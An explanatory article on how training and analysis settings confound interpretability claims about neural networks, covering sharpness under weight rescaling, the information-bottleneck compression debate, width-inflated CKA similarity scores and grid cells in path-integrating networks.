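# Confounding factors in interpretability claims about neural networks

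## What it means for a claim about a network's internals to be confounded

Interpretability research typically tries to explain what a neural network does by linking a number computed from its internals to its performance. The link is confounded when some other factor, such as a choice made before training, produced both, so that they vary together although neither causes the other.

### Networks, training and generalisation

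A neural network is a calculation that turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Its weights are the adjustable numbers in that calculation, which stay fixed after training. Its activations are the intermediate results, which differ from input to input. Most networks have layers, each of which works on the activations of the previous layer.

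During training, an optimiser changes the network's weights in many small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on a set of training examples. Each step usually uses a small random batch of these examples. The training settings are the choices people make before training: the architecture (how many layers, how wide, how connected), the loss function, the optimiser and its hyperparameters. Typical hyperparameters are the batch size; the learning rate, which scales each step; and weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero throughout training.

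Two training runs with the same settings tend to end with different weights because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Measuring how much they matter requires training again with new seeds, which is expensive for language models. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to an existing family of language models, bringing it to ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found training largely stable, with some exceptions.

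People usually want a network to perform well on data it was not trained on. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) defines the generalisation gap as the error rate on new data minus the error rate on the training data. A network that misclassifies 1% of its training images and 8% of new ones has a gap of seven percentage points.

Grokking is generalisation that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, described it in small transformers trained to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. In their best-known run, the task was division modulo 97, with half of the table used for training. Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. The network showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until 100,000 steps, and accuracy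 there took close to a million steps to catch up. That run used no weight decay, although weight decay greatly reduced the amount of data needed in the group's other experiments. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, later induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and other models that are not neural networks. The long delay attracts interpretability researchers because something inside the network must be changing while training accuracy stays the same, but it can also mislead them because many things change in that time.

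### Claims about many networks and claims about one

An internal quantity is any number computable from a network's weights or activations. For example, the weight norm is the overall size of the weights, usually the square root of the sum of their squares. Sharpness is how fast the training loss rises on perturbing the weights, and a solution is flat if the loss rises slowly. Behaviour is what the network does on inputs, such as its test accuracy or its answers to a set of prompts.

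Some claims compare many networks. "Flatter networks generalise better" is the classic case, and Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, made an influential argument for it. Practitioners had noticed that networks do worse on new data when training uses large batches instead of the usual 32 to 512 examples. Keskar and colleagues reported that large batches tend to lead to sharp solutions and small batches to flat ones, and offered sharpness as the reason for the drop. (They call the drop itself the "generalization gap", a different use of the phrase from the one above.)

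Other claims are about parts of a single network, such as "this circuit produces this answer", where a circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections. With no population of networks to compare, the researcher varies the prompts or edits the activations and observes the output. Much of this work is called mechanistic interpretability, a term that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reserves for analyses that both engage with a model's internals and establish cause and effect by intervening on them. It also points out that two models with identical inputs and outputs may carry out radically different computations, so finding a circuit in one network doesn't guarantee that another network with the same test score has a similar one.

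When a study compares many networks, the most obvious possible confounders are the training settings, because they vary from network to network. Within one network, the training settings are constant, so they cannot make anything vary together. The likely confounders are instead other properties of the prompts, or activations elsewhere in the network that affect both the component under study and the answer. Both kinds of claim can also be confounded by analysis settings, which are the choices a researcher makes when studying a network after training, such as the metric, the set of prompts, and the method of ablation (removing a component or replacing its activation).

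### Three causal pictures

Suppose that, across a collection of networks, low values of an internal quantity correlate with small generalisation gaps. Jiang and colleagues compare two explanations. In the direct-cause explanation, a hyperparameter changes the quantity, which in turn changes the gap, so lowering the quantity by other means would also shrink the gap. In the shared-cause explanation, the hyperparameter is a confounder that changes the quantity and the gap by separate routes, so lowering the quantity by other means would leave the gap unchanged. The correlation looks the same in either case.

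Batch size could easily confound the argument about sharpness. It might make solutions sharp and, independently, make them generalise badly. Jiang and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from experiments that change only one or two hyperparameters, and batch size is one of their two examples. A comparison of batch sizes therefore cannot show on its own whether sharpness causes poor generalisation. Keskar and colleagues may still be right, since sharpness measures did comparatively well in Jiang and colleagues' own study of more than 10,000 networks.

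A claim can also be confounded by a measurement artefact, in which a measurement setting changes the measured number but not the network's behaviour. For example, measuring one network's sharpness with small and then large perturbations of its weights will generally give different numbers, though the network classifies every image exactly as before. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask interpretability researchers to state their claims in the language of causal inference. They give the example of saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that matter most to an output. A saliency map depends on the baseline and the perturbation scheme that the analyst picks, neither of which is a property of the model. They note the same problem in experiments that edit activations, where the effect of an edit may reflect where the replacement activation came from, how the researcher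 inserted it, or how strongly.

A measurement artefact is not strictly a confounder, because it changes only the measured value, but it can mislead in a similar way. If a metric inflates a quantity more in some networks than in others, it can create a ranking that happens to match the networks' behaviour, or hide a ranking that really does match it.

These pictures can be true at the same time. A learning rate might affect the generalization gap partly through sharpness and partly in other ways, while the reported sharpness also depends on the size of the perturbation. Whether the quantity causes the behaviour then has no yes-or-no answer, and one has to ask how much of the relation remains when the settings are held fixed.

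### An example with eight networks

An invented example shows how a shared cause can appear in data. Four networks are trained at one learning rate and four at another, with all other training settings the same.

| Learning rate | Internal quantity | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 1, 3 |
| High | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 5, 7 |

The usual score for such data is Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau), which measures how consistently two quantities put the same items in the same order. *Generalization Bounds with Data-dependent Fractal Dimensions* (2023) gives the recipe. Take every possible pair of networks. Score the pair +1 if the network with the larger quantity also has the larger gap, and −1 if it has the smaller one. Then average the scores:

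τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means the two orders are identical, and a τ of −1 means one is the reverse of the other. If the two quantities are independent, τ differs from zero only by chance.

Eight networks form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. Sixteen of these join a low-rate network to a high-rate one, and all sixteen score +1 because every high-rate network has both a larger quantity and a larger gap than every low-rate network. That leaves six pairs within each learning rate. At the low rate, the network with the larger quantity also has the larger gap in three pairs (quantities 1 and 2, 1 and 4, and 3 and 4), which score +1. It has the smaller gap in the other three (1 and 3, 2 and 3, and 2 and 4), which score −1, so the six scores cancel. The high-rate networks follow the same pattern. So τ is 16/28 ≈ 0.57 over all eight networks and 0 within each learning rate.

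The 0.57 is correct, and someone who had to pick one of these eight networks without seeing its test results would do well to pick one with a low quantity. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes τ as a guide to this kind of selection. It also cautions that τ ignores which hyperparameters differ, so τ can be high when a study mixes groups of networks with different hyperparameters. In the invented data, the quantity is informative only because it indicates the learning rate. Once the learning rate is known, the order of the quantities does not help predict the order of the gaps.

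However, the two zeros do not prove that the quantity has no effect. In all eight networks the gap is within 2 of the quantity, so the numbers also fit a direct cause with some noise. A shared cause fits slightly better, since predicting the average gap for each learning rate (2.5 or 6.5) is never off by more than 1.5. But four networks per group are far too few to decide between the two explanations, because reversing a single pair changes the τ within a group by 1/3. More seeds at each learning rate would help, as would an experiment that changed the quantity directly while holding the learning rate fixed.

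### What a probe, an edit and a single prompt can support

That last remark rests on a distinction from causal inference. Judea Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns which things occur together in observed data. Intervention concerns what happens if one changes something, such as doubling a price. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one, so observation alone cannot answer a question about intervention, and the eight networks supply only associations.

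Joshi and colleagues apply the scheme to claims about a single network's internals. Their running example is refusal. A language model refuses some requests and complies with others, and researchers want to know which activations cause the refusals.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a small model, on the activations at one layer to predict whether the language model will refuse a request. If the probe is accurate, then p(y | h) ≠ p(y), which means that knowing the activations h changes the probability of refusal y. This supports the claim that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer represents or computes refusal, because an earlier layer may encode some other concept that is a shared cause of both the activations and the refusal. For example, if the requests the model refuses also tend to be rude, a probe could predict refusal from a layer that encodes only rudeness.

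The researcher now overwrites the activations at that layer with a chosen value h̃, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and counts refusals. The researcher then compares p(y | do(h := h̃)), where "do" marks a value the experimenter has imposed, with the ordinary refusal rate p(y). Because the earlier layers no longer determine h, a concept encoded in them cannot explain a difference between the two. If the rate changes, the researcher may say that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. Joshi and colleagues would not accept the stronger claims that this is *the* refusal mechanism, since other pathways may have the same effect, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals). Barez and colleagues likewise treat evidence that an intervention changes a behaviour as much weaker than a precise identification of the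 mechanism behind it.

The remaining kind of claim is about a single prompt. For example, after a prompt jailbreaks the model, a researcher might say that a certain change in the activations would have made the model refuse. Good enough evidence supports that claim only for that run of the network. According to Joshi and colleagues, establishing it requires inferring everything else that determined the original run, holding that fixed, making the change and working out the result. They argue that this takes an explicit model of how the variables inside the network depend on one another. On their account, most counterfactual claims in interpretability are really claims about interventions, worded as counterfactuals.

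This is the most debatable part of their scheme. A researcher can run the same prompt through the same weights twice, with a single edit the second time, whereas a doctor cannot give the same patient both the drug and the placebo. If the claim is only about activations, this comes close to observing the counterfactual directly. The counterfactual is harder to observe when the claim is about a concept, as in "the model would have refused had it recognised the request as harmful", because the researcher has to know which edit amounts to recognising harm and what else that edit changes.

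In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the level of evidence that each claim's method can provide with the level that its wording suggests. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording suggested stronger evidence than the method can provide, usually by one level, as when researchers edit activations and then describe the result as "the circuit" for a task. The share was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, but it was higher in papers on circuit discovery (64% on average) than in applied work (35%).

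Language models did the annotation behind these figures, with human oversight, and agreed only moderately with one another. The scheme treats the verb "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, though many researchers use it to mean only "is decodable from", and it ignores hedges such as "may". When Joshi and colleagues excluded cases that rested only on conventional phrasing, the share fell to 47%. They present the result as a measure of how readers could misunderstand the papers, and do not suggest that the findings are unreliable. One of the papers they used to calibrate the annotation is strongly worded, and its findings have held up in independent replications.

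In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined whether papers state the assumptions under which an experiment would identify a cause. An experiment that edits one component, for example, usually assumes that the edit does not activate a dormant parallel circuit. None of the ten interpretability papers in their main audit had a section devoted to such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five presented a validation score, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as causal support in its own right. Lin and Liu object that a description can match the network well and still pick out a correlate of the cause. They chose the ten papers deliberately, so the counts are weak evidence about the field as a whole. A follow-up audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could have missed one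 in the body of a paper.

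## Check what the measured number depends on

The easiest way to test a claim about an internal quantity is to check what else can change it. This often takes only algebra, or a second measurement of the same networks. Sometimes the quantity can change while the network gives exactly the same output for every input, so the quantity alone cannot determine the behaviour. In other cases, it differs between networks merely because they differ in width, depth or activation function (the fixed function that each neuron applies to its weighted sum of inputs). Comparing the quantity across those networks then partly measures the difference in their architectures.

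Sharpness, the information in hidden layers and the similarity between networks all fail this test, though prominent claims have relied on them. A quantity that fails may still track behaviour among networks trained with the same recipe and measured the same way, but the claim then has to specify the recipe and the method.

### Sharpness

Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying a ReLU's input by ten therefore multiplies its output by ten. If you multiply all the weights leading into a ReLU layer by ten and divide all the weights leading out of it by ten, the two changes cancel and the network computes the same function. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) used this rescaling to show that the usual measures of sharpness can change arbitrarily while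 generalisation stays the same.

Two weights are enough to see it. Let the network's output be w₁w₂, the target 1 and the loss L = (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. The loss is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1, which includes the points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The second derivatives measure how steeply the loss curves upwards as each weight changes:

∂²L/∂w₁² = w₂² and ∂²L/∂w₂² = w₁²

Their sum is the trace of the Hessian (the table of all second derivatives), a common measure of sharpness. It is 1 + 1 = 2 at (1, 1) and 0.01 + 100 = 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Another common measure, the curvature in the steepest direction, gives the same two values here because the loss is flat in the perpendicular direction. By either measure, the second solution is about fifty times as sharp as the first, although the two networks are the same function and so make the same errors on new data.

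Other definitions of flatness are no better. Keskar and colleagues used the highest loss within a small distance of the solution. In the slightly modified form that Dinh and colleagues use, with a distance of 0.1, the highest loss is about 0.01 around (1, 1) but 0.5 around (10, 0.1), because a step of 0.1 can double the second weight and therefore the output. An older definition uses the size of the connected region where the loss stays low. In the example, that region follows the curve w₁w₂ = 1 and has infinite area, so all solutions count as equally flat.

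Dinh and colleagues prove the general versions for ReLU networks. Any minimum with some curvature has an equivalent minimum with as much curvature as one likes, and in deeper networks rescaling can make the loss steep in many directions at once. Only one measure withstood this, a variant of Keskar and colleagues' measure that restricts perturbations to a random subset of directions. Even that fails under weight normalisation, a common technique that stores each weight vector as a length and a direction.

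None of this contradicts the observation that started the debate. Training from ordinary starting weights may rarely end at anything as lopsided as (10, 0.1), and Dinh and colleagues accept that the solutions found in practice tend to be flatter when they generalise well. What the rescaling rules out is that flatness, as usually measured, is enough to explain good generalisation. (Whether it even predicts generalisation depends on the data and the architecture, as Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found for two-layer ReLU networks.)

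The rescaling also suggests that weight decay could be a confounder. In the two-weight example, the sum of the second derivatives is w₁² + w₂², which is the square of the weight norm. Weight decay would therefore pull a network from (10, 0.1) towards (1, 1), greatly reducing its sharpness while hardly changing its output. If weight decay also improved generalisation by some other route, flat networks would generalise better even if flatness itself had no effect.

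One remedy is to multiply each second derivative by the square of its own weight. When a rescaling multiplies a weight by α, it divides the matching second derivative by α², so the product stays the same. In the example, the corrected sum is w₁²w₂² + w₂²w₁², which is 2 at both points. This amounts to perturbing every weight by a percentage of its size rather than by a fixed amount. Raising either weight by 10% changes the output from 1 to 1.1 and the loss from 0 to 0.005, at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Such a measure, for example relative flatness, is a better candidate for a cause because an experimenter cannot change it just by rescaling.

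The correction also has limits. A weight of exactly zero adds nothing to the corrected sum, however steeply the loss would rise if that weight changed. The correction also deals only with rescaling. Dinh and colleagues also show that describing the same set of functions with different parameters can make any chosen minimum flatter or sharper than the others, so anyone making a claim about flatness has to say which parameters it refers to.

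### Information in hidden layers

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one thing reveals about another. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tracked the mutual information between each layer's activations and the input, and between those activations and the correct label, during training. They reported a short fitting phase, in which the network learns the labels, and then a long compression phase, in which information about the input slowly falls. They attributed the compression to the random fluctuations of stochastic gradient descent, the standard optimiser, which works on small random batches. The two phases also offered an appealing explanation of generalisation, in which a network first learns the labels and then discards the details of the input that don't matter.

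The experiment used the 4,096 possible 12-bit inputs, each with a yes-or-no label. The network was small, with hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons. Its activation function was tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

In an ordinary network, the activations are a fixed function of the input, and two different inputs almost always produce at least slightly different activations. The activations then identify the input completely, so with 4,096 equally likely inputs they carry log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits of information about the input throughout training. For inputs that vary continuously, the information is usually infinite. To get a number that could change, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted each activation into one of 30 equal bins between −1 and 1 and calculated the information from the bins. The network's later layers receive the exact values, not the bins.

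In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) traced the compression to using tanh with equal-width bins. Their simplest model has one hidden neuron, which multiplies a normally distributed input by a weight and applies tanh. While the weight is small, the activations lie close to zero and occupy few bins. As the weight grows, they spread over more bins, so the bin reveals more about the input. Once the weight is very large, nearly every activation is close to −1 or 1 and falls into one of the two outermost bins, so the bin reveals little more than the input's sign, or about 1 bit. Training usually starts with small weights and enlarges them, so the measured information rises and then falls. ReLU has no upper limit, so although half of the inputs give zero, the activations for the other half keep spreading over more bins as the weight grows,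 and the measured information only rises.

Full networks behaved the same way. Saxe and colleagues reproduced the compression phase with tanh, using the original code. When they switched to ReLU, with 100 equal bins covering the whole range of activations, information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They also used a different estimator on larger networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The tanh layers again compressed and the ReLU layers did not, although the MNIST comparison used only one training run of each network.

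Unlike the activation function, the bins affect only the analysis, and changing them alone also changed the result. Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins evenly in each neuron's input instead of its output, which puts many narrow bins close to −1 and 1. Compression then disappeared from most layers of the tanh network. When the bins were as fine as the computer's numerical precision, the information in most layers stayed at 12 bits.

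The rescaling that changes sharpness without changing the function also changes the measured information. In a linear network with output w₁w₂X, where the input X is normally distributed with variance 1, an analyst can keep the information finite by adding noise of variance 1 to the hidden activation w₁X. The information is then ½ log₂(1 + w₁²) bits. (Saxe and colleagues omit the ½, which doesn't affect their argument.) That gives 0.5 bits for the weights (1, 1) and 3.3 bits for (10, 0.1), which produce the same function.

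Saxe and colleagues tested the other parts of the theory as well. Gradient descent on the whole training set at once, which has no random batches, produced much the same compression as the stochastic kind, so the randomness is not needed. As for generalisation, they found every combination:

| | Generalised well | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | tanh network on the original task | tanh network trained on 30% of the data |
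| Did not compress | ReLU network; one linear network | linear network with as many training examples as inputs |

One experiment gave more support to the intuition behind the theory. When 70 of a linear network's 100 inputs were pure noise, information about those 70 rose and then fell during training, although information about the whole input did not fall. But the decrease happened while the network was learning the useful inputs, with no separate phase afterwards.

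Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied during the conference's public peer review, accusing Saxe and colleagues of not knowing how to estimate mutual information and presenting a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression with ReLU (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2022, recount the exchange in *Information Bottleneck*). Noshad and colleagues then applied their own new estimator to the ReLU case and found compression.

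By 2020 the literature was divided on compression. In *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, Geiger (2020) reviewed 20 sets of experiments. Lorenzen and colleagues count six that found compression, five that did not and nine with mixed results. One of the five was by Shwartz-Ziv and a new co-author. Geiger argues that much of the conflict is only apparent, because different estimators measure different things under the same name. Binned information falls when several inputs land in the same bin, as happens when activations shrink or cluster. This may well be a real change in the network, but it is a change in the distances between activations relative to bin size, and usually no information is lost in the strict sense. Training settings matter too. In one of the studies Geiger covers, ReLU networks compressed when trained with weight decay. Without weight decay, some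 random starting weights led to compression, but the average over many did not show any.

Lorenzen and colleagues tried to settle the argument by removing the bins. They trained networks whose activations can take only 256 values, so the networks really do lose information and the loss can be calculated exactly. Over 50 repetitions of the original task, the output layer compressed with both tanh and ReLU. Among the hidden layers, only the last one compressed with tanh, and none did with ReLU. ReLU layers compressed slightly when the group forced MNIST digits through a layer of two neurons, which lowered accuracy to about 90%. In wider networks, which scored above 95%, the information stayed at its maximum. The result still depends on the number of permitted values, since networks with fewer values lose more information, but that number is now a property of the network rather than the analyst's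 choice.

So the original finding was not just an artefact of binning, as Lorenzen and colleagues say, but it does not hold for deep networks in general. They concede that they could not settle the controversy, because whether the compression phase appears depends on the architecture. The link between compression and generalisation has less support. Geiger judged the evidence against a causal link more convincing than the evidence for one, partly because convolutional networks (the usual design for images) can classify very well while keeping nearly all the information about their inputs. In *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Renyi's Entropy*, Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues (2019) found compression mostly on the training data. They also found that early stopping, a common precaution against overfitting, tends to end training before compression begins, which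 if anything ties compression to overfitting.

### Similarity between networks

Researchers often ask whether two networks have learned the same thing by running both on the same inputs and comparing their activations. A popular score is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1. Let X hold one network's activations at some layer, with a row for each of n inputs and a column for each neuron, and let Y hold the other's. After subtracting each column's average,

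CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Dividing each product by n − 1 leaves the score unchanged and turns the entries into covariances. The numerator then collects the covariances between neurons of different networks, and the denominator those between neurons of the same network.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that wide layers get high scores even when they have nothing in common. To see why, suppose both layers have d neurons and every activation in them is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

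- **Numerator.** The true covariance between any two neurons is zero, but in a sample of n inputs it misses zero by a random amount whose square averages about 1/n. There are d² such pairs, so the numerator is about d²/n.
- **Denominator.** Within one network, each neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which is about 1, and these add up to d. The covariances between different neurons add about d²/n. Each norm is the square root of d + d²/n, so the product of the two norms is d + d²/n.

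Dividing one by the other gives

chance CKA ≈ (d²/n) / (d + d²/n) = (d/n) / (1 + d/n)

With n = 1,000 inputs and layers of 100 neurons, this is 100/1,100, or 0.09. With layers of 1,000 neurons, it is 1,000/2,000, or 0.5. The individual chance covariances are no larger in the wide layers, but there are a million of them instead of ten thousand. A researcher who compared ever wider networks on the same 1,000 inputs would see similarity rise steadily even if the networks were unrelated. Using 10,000 inputs would lower the value for the 1,000-neuron layers from 0.5 to 0.09.

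Activations in real networks are correlated with one another, which makes a layer behave like a narrower one and lowers the baseline, so the formula is only a rough guide. Still, when Gröger and colleagues compared image models that differed within each family only in width, using 1,024 images throughout, the score attainable by chance rose with width (correlation 0.88). They also prove that, for a fixed number of inputs and under similar assumptions about the activations, CKA approaches 1 as width grows, however weak the true similarity is.

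Depth also inflates the score. Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two networks should match, so they commonly compute the score for every pair of layers and report the highest. Two networks with 2 layers each have 4 pairs, and two with 12 layers each have 144. If each pair had a 1% chance of passing some threshold by luck, and the pairs were independent, at least one would pass 4% of the time in the shallow networks and 76% of the time in the deep ones. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but it still grows with depth. Deep networks also tend to be wide, so depth and width often inflate the score together.

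Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling. They keep X as it is, put the rows of Y in random order, and compute the score again. The shuffled data have the same widths, the same number of inputs and the same activations, but each row of X now sits beside the activations for some unrelated input, so any remaining similarity is due to chance. They repeat this at least 200 times and take as the threshold τ the value that only about 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

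(score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ

A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.56 if τ is 0.09, but 0.2 if τ is 0.5. When the reported result is the best of many layer pairs, each shuffle has to repeat that selection. The researcher shuffles the inputs in the same random order for every layer of the second network, recomputes every pair and keeps the highest score. Calibrating each pair separately and then picking the best still favours deep networks. The method also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as several frames from one video, the shuffling has to account for them.

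The correction matters for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even when some are trained on images and others on text, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. Part of the evidence was that better language models have activations more similar to those of vision models. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. For each similarity measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlates with the language model's ability, before and after calibration.

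| Measure of similarity | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation; 48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours, 10 per input | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared nearest neighbours, 100 per input | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The first three measures compare the overall geometry of the activations. Most of their trend was due to width and depth, but a moderate correlation remains for linear CKA and Procrustes. The version of CKA in the second row already accounts for width, yet it showed a clear trend that vanished only after calibration. This fits the idea that picking the best layers had contributed to the trend.

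The measures in the last two rows test whether inputs that are close together in one network are also close together in the other. For each input, the overlap is the fraction of its k nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks. By chance this averages k/(n − 1) for n inputs, or about 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs, regardless of the networks' width. There was therefore little inflation to remove, and the trend barely changed. A test with video models gave the same pattern.

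Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic version, since networks with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours, while the reverse need not hold. Overall similarity was still above chance in all 204 pairs, but its growth with ability largely disappeared.

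They add that the networks agree only on which items are neighbours, not on how close those neighbours are. The evidence for the claim about closeness is weaker. It comes from a version of CKA that responds only to very small distances and gave raw scores close to 1 for almost everything. A score that varies so little could easily miss real agreement.

Shuffling also tests only whether the observed similarity is greater than it would be if the networks' representations were unrelated. It cannot explain why two networks agree about neighbours, and testing whether untrained networks would agree as well requires a separate check. Earlier work that Gröger and colleagues cite attributes the convergence to shared training data, scale and training objectives. Finding out which of these matters means comparing networks that differ in only one of them at a time.

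## Vary the seed, architecture, loss and optimiser

The most direct way to learn whether a training setting produced a result is to change the setting and train again. Many studies skip this because training is expensive. Researchers train a few networks on a task, find the same structure in all of them and conclude that the task produced it. But the networks in one study usually share an architecture, a loss, an optimiser and a kind of training target, any of which might have produced the structure. Training more copies with the same settings tests only the influence of the seed.

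### Grid cells in networks trained to navigate

Grid cells are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex of mammals. Each fires whenever the animal reaches any point of a regular triangular lattice. Disrupting these cells impairs path integration, the ability to track one's position by adding up one's own movements. If artificial networks trained only to path-integrate also developed grid cells, that would suggest that brains have them because path integration requires them.

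In *Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents* (2018), Banino, Barry and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next, on simulated rodent paths through a square arena 2.2 metres wide. The network received the movements as input and was trained mainly to predict the activity of artificial place cells, each of which is active near one spot in the arena. A layer of 512 units preceded the output, and dropout (a common form of regularisation) silenced a random half of them at every step. After training, 129 of the 512 units had significantly hexagonal activity maps. The researchers retrained the network 100 times and found similar shares, averaging 23% with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points.

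A hundred successes are strong evidence that the seed hardly matters. If even 3% of runs failed, the probability of 100 successes in a row would be only about 5%. But all 100 runs used the same settings, and Banino and colleagues found that no grid-like units emerged without regularisation such as dropout. They still described their result as the emergence of grid-like representations in "a generic network trained to path integrate".

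Other settings also mattered. In *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, Li, Deng and Wang (2020) tested a similar network with a high or low learning rate and with strict or loose gradient clipping, which limits how far one batch can move the weights. Only a low rate with strict clipping gave hexagonal grids, and high rates gave square ones. They also obtained grid-like maps from a network without memory that estimated location from camera images, so path integration was not necessary for such maps.

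Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, also questioned the original measurement. The usual grid score measures how close a unit's activity map is to six-fold symmetry. They found that the units in Banino and colleagues' network scored no higher than smoothed random noise. They obtained much more regular hexagons by keeping the units' activity from going below zero and by giving each artificial place cell a surround, a ring around its preferred spot where its target activity is suppressed.

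They tried these changes in three architectures. In all three, broad targets without a surround gave square grids, adding the surround gave irregular patterns, and adding the non-negativity constraint as well gave hexagonal grids. One of the architectures does no path integration. The pattern therefore depended on the target and the constraint, and neither the architecture nor the navigation task was decisive. In the paper's highlights, they nevertheless attribute hexagonal grids to path integration with non-negative firing and do not mention the surround.

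Sorscher and colleagues published an early version of this theory in 2019. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested it and its rivals in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022) by training more than 11,000 networks. They varied the architecture, activation function, optimiser, loss, dropout, starting weights, seed and target, and concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before. A network passed the navigation test if its average position error was below 10 cm. It counted as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a grid score above 0.8.

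Most of the networks learned to navigate, but few had a unit that passed the lenient test for grids. That share depends on how many runs of each kind the sweep contains, so it means little on its own, and comparing targets is more informative. Grids emerged when the targets were a difference of softmaxes, a particular kind of bump with a surround, but not when they were plain coordinates or simple Gaussian bumps. A short calculation can explain why the difference of softmaxes produces grids.

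### Why the target decides the pattern

Sorscher and colleagues' theory leaves out movement and asks which activity maps would let a linear output layer reproduce the targets best. Any map is a sum of waves of different frequencies. According to the theory, training favours the waves that are strongest in the target. Take a target bump made of a Gaussian of width σ minus another that is twice as wide. At frequency k its strength is proportional to

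S(k) = V₁ exp(−σ²k²/2) − V₂ exp(−2σ²k²)

where V₁ and V₂ are the volumes under the two Gaussians, each proportional to height times width squared. The power of the wave is S². Frequency zero means uniform activity with no pattern, so a lattice can form only if some other frequency has more power. With V₁ set to 1, the three kinds of target compare as follows.

| Target | Power at frequency zero | Highest peak at another frequency |
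|---|---|---|
| Gaussian bump (V₂ = 0) | 1 | none |
| Two Gaussians of equal height (V₂ = 4) | 9 | 0.09 |
| Difference of softmaxes (V₂ = 1) | 0 | 0.22 |

A softmax scales each set of activities to add up to 1. The two volumes are therefore equal, apart from effects at the walls, and cancel at frequency zero. The strongest remaining wave has a wavelength of about 6.5σ, so the experimenter sets the grid spacing by choosing σ. In the sweep, the spacing did increase steadily with the target's width.

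The published methods described Gaussians of equal height, but Schaeffer and colleagues found softmaxes in the accompanying code. When they followed the published description, no grids appeared. Even targets with the right frequencies usually failed to produce them. In a dense sweep of the range where the theory predicts lattices, one of 1,086 runs scored at least as well as the softmax networks, and two runs that differed from it only in their seed scored poorly. With more realistic place cells, which had several preferred spots of various sizes, the networks navigated just as accurately but formed no grids.

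### The reply and later work

Sorscher and colleagues replied later in 2022, in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. Their opponents, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, describe the reply in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023). By this account, Sorscher and colleagues took the sweep as an accusation of undisclosed fine-tuning, and maintained that their theory already covered its results. They also presented networks whose grids survived when the target's width varied from 11 to 13 cm, a narrower range than the original sweep's 8 to 20 cm. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the sweep with networks as large as those in the reply, grids again disappeared at many widths. The two findings are compatible, since grids could tolerate small changes in width but not large ones.

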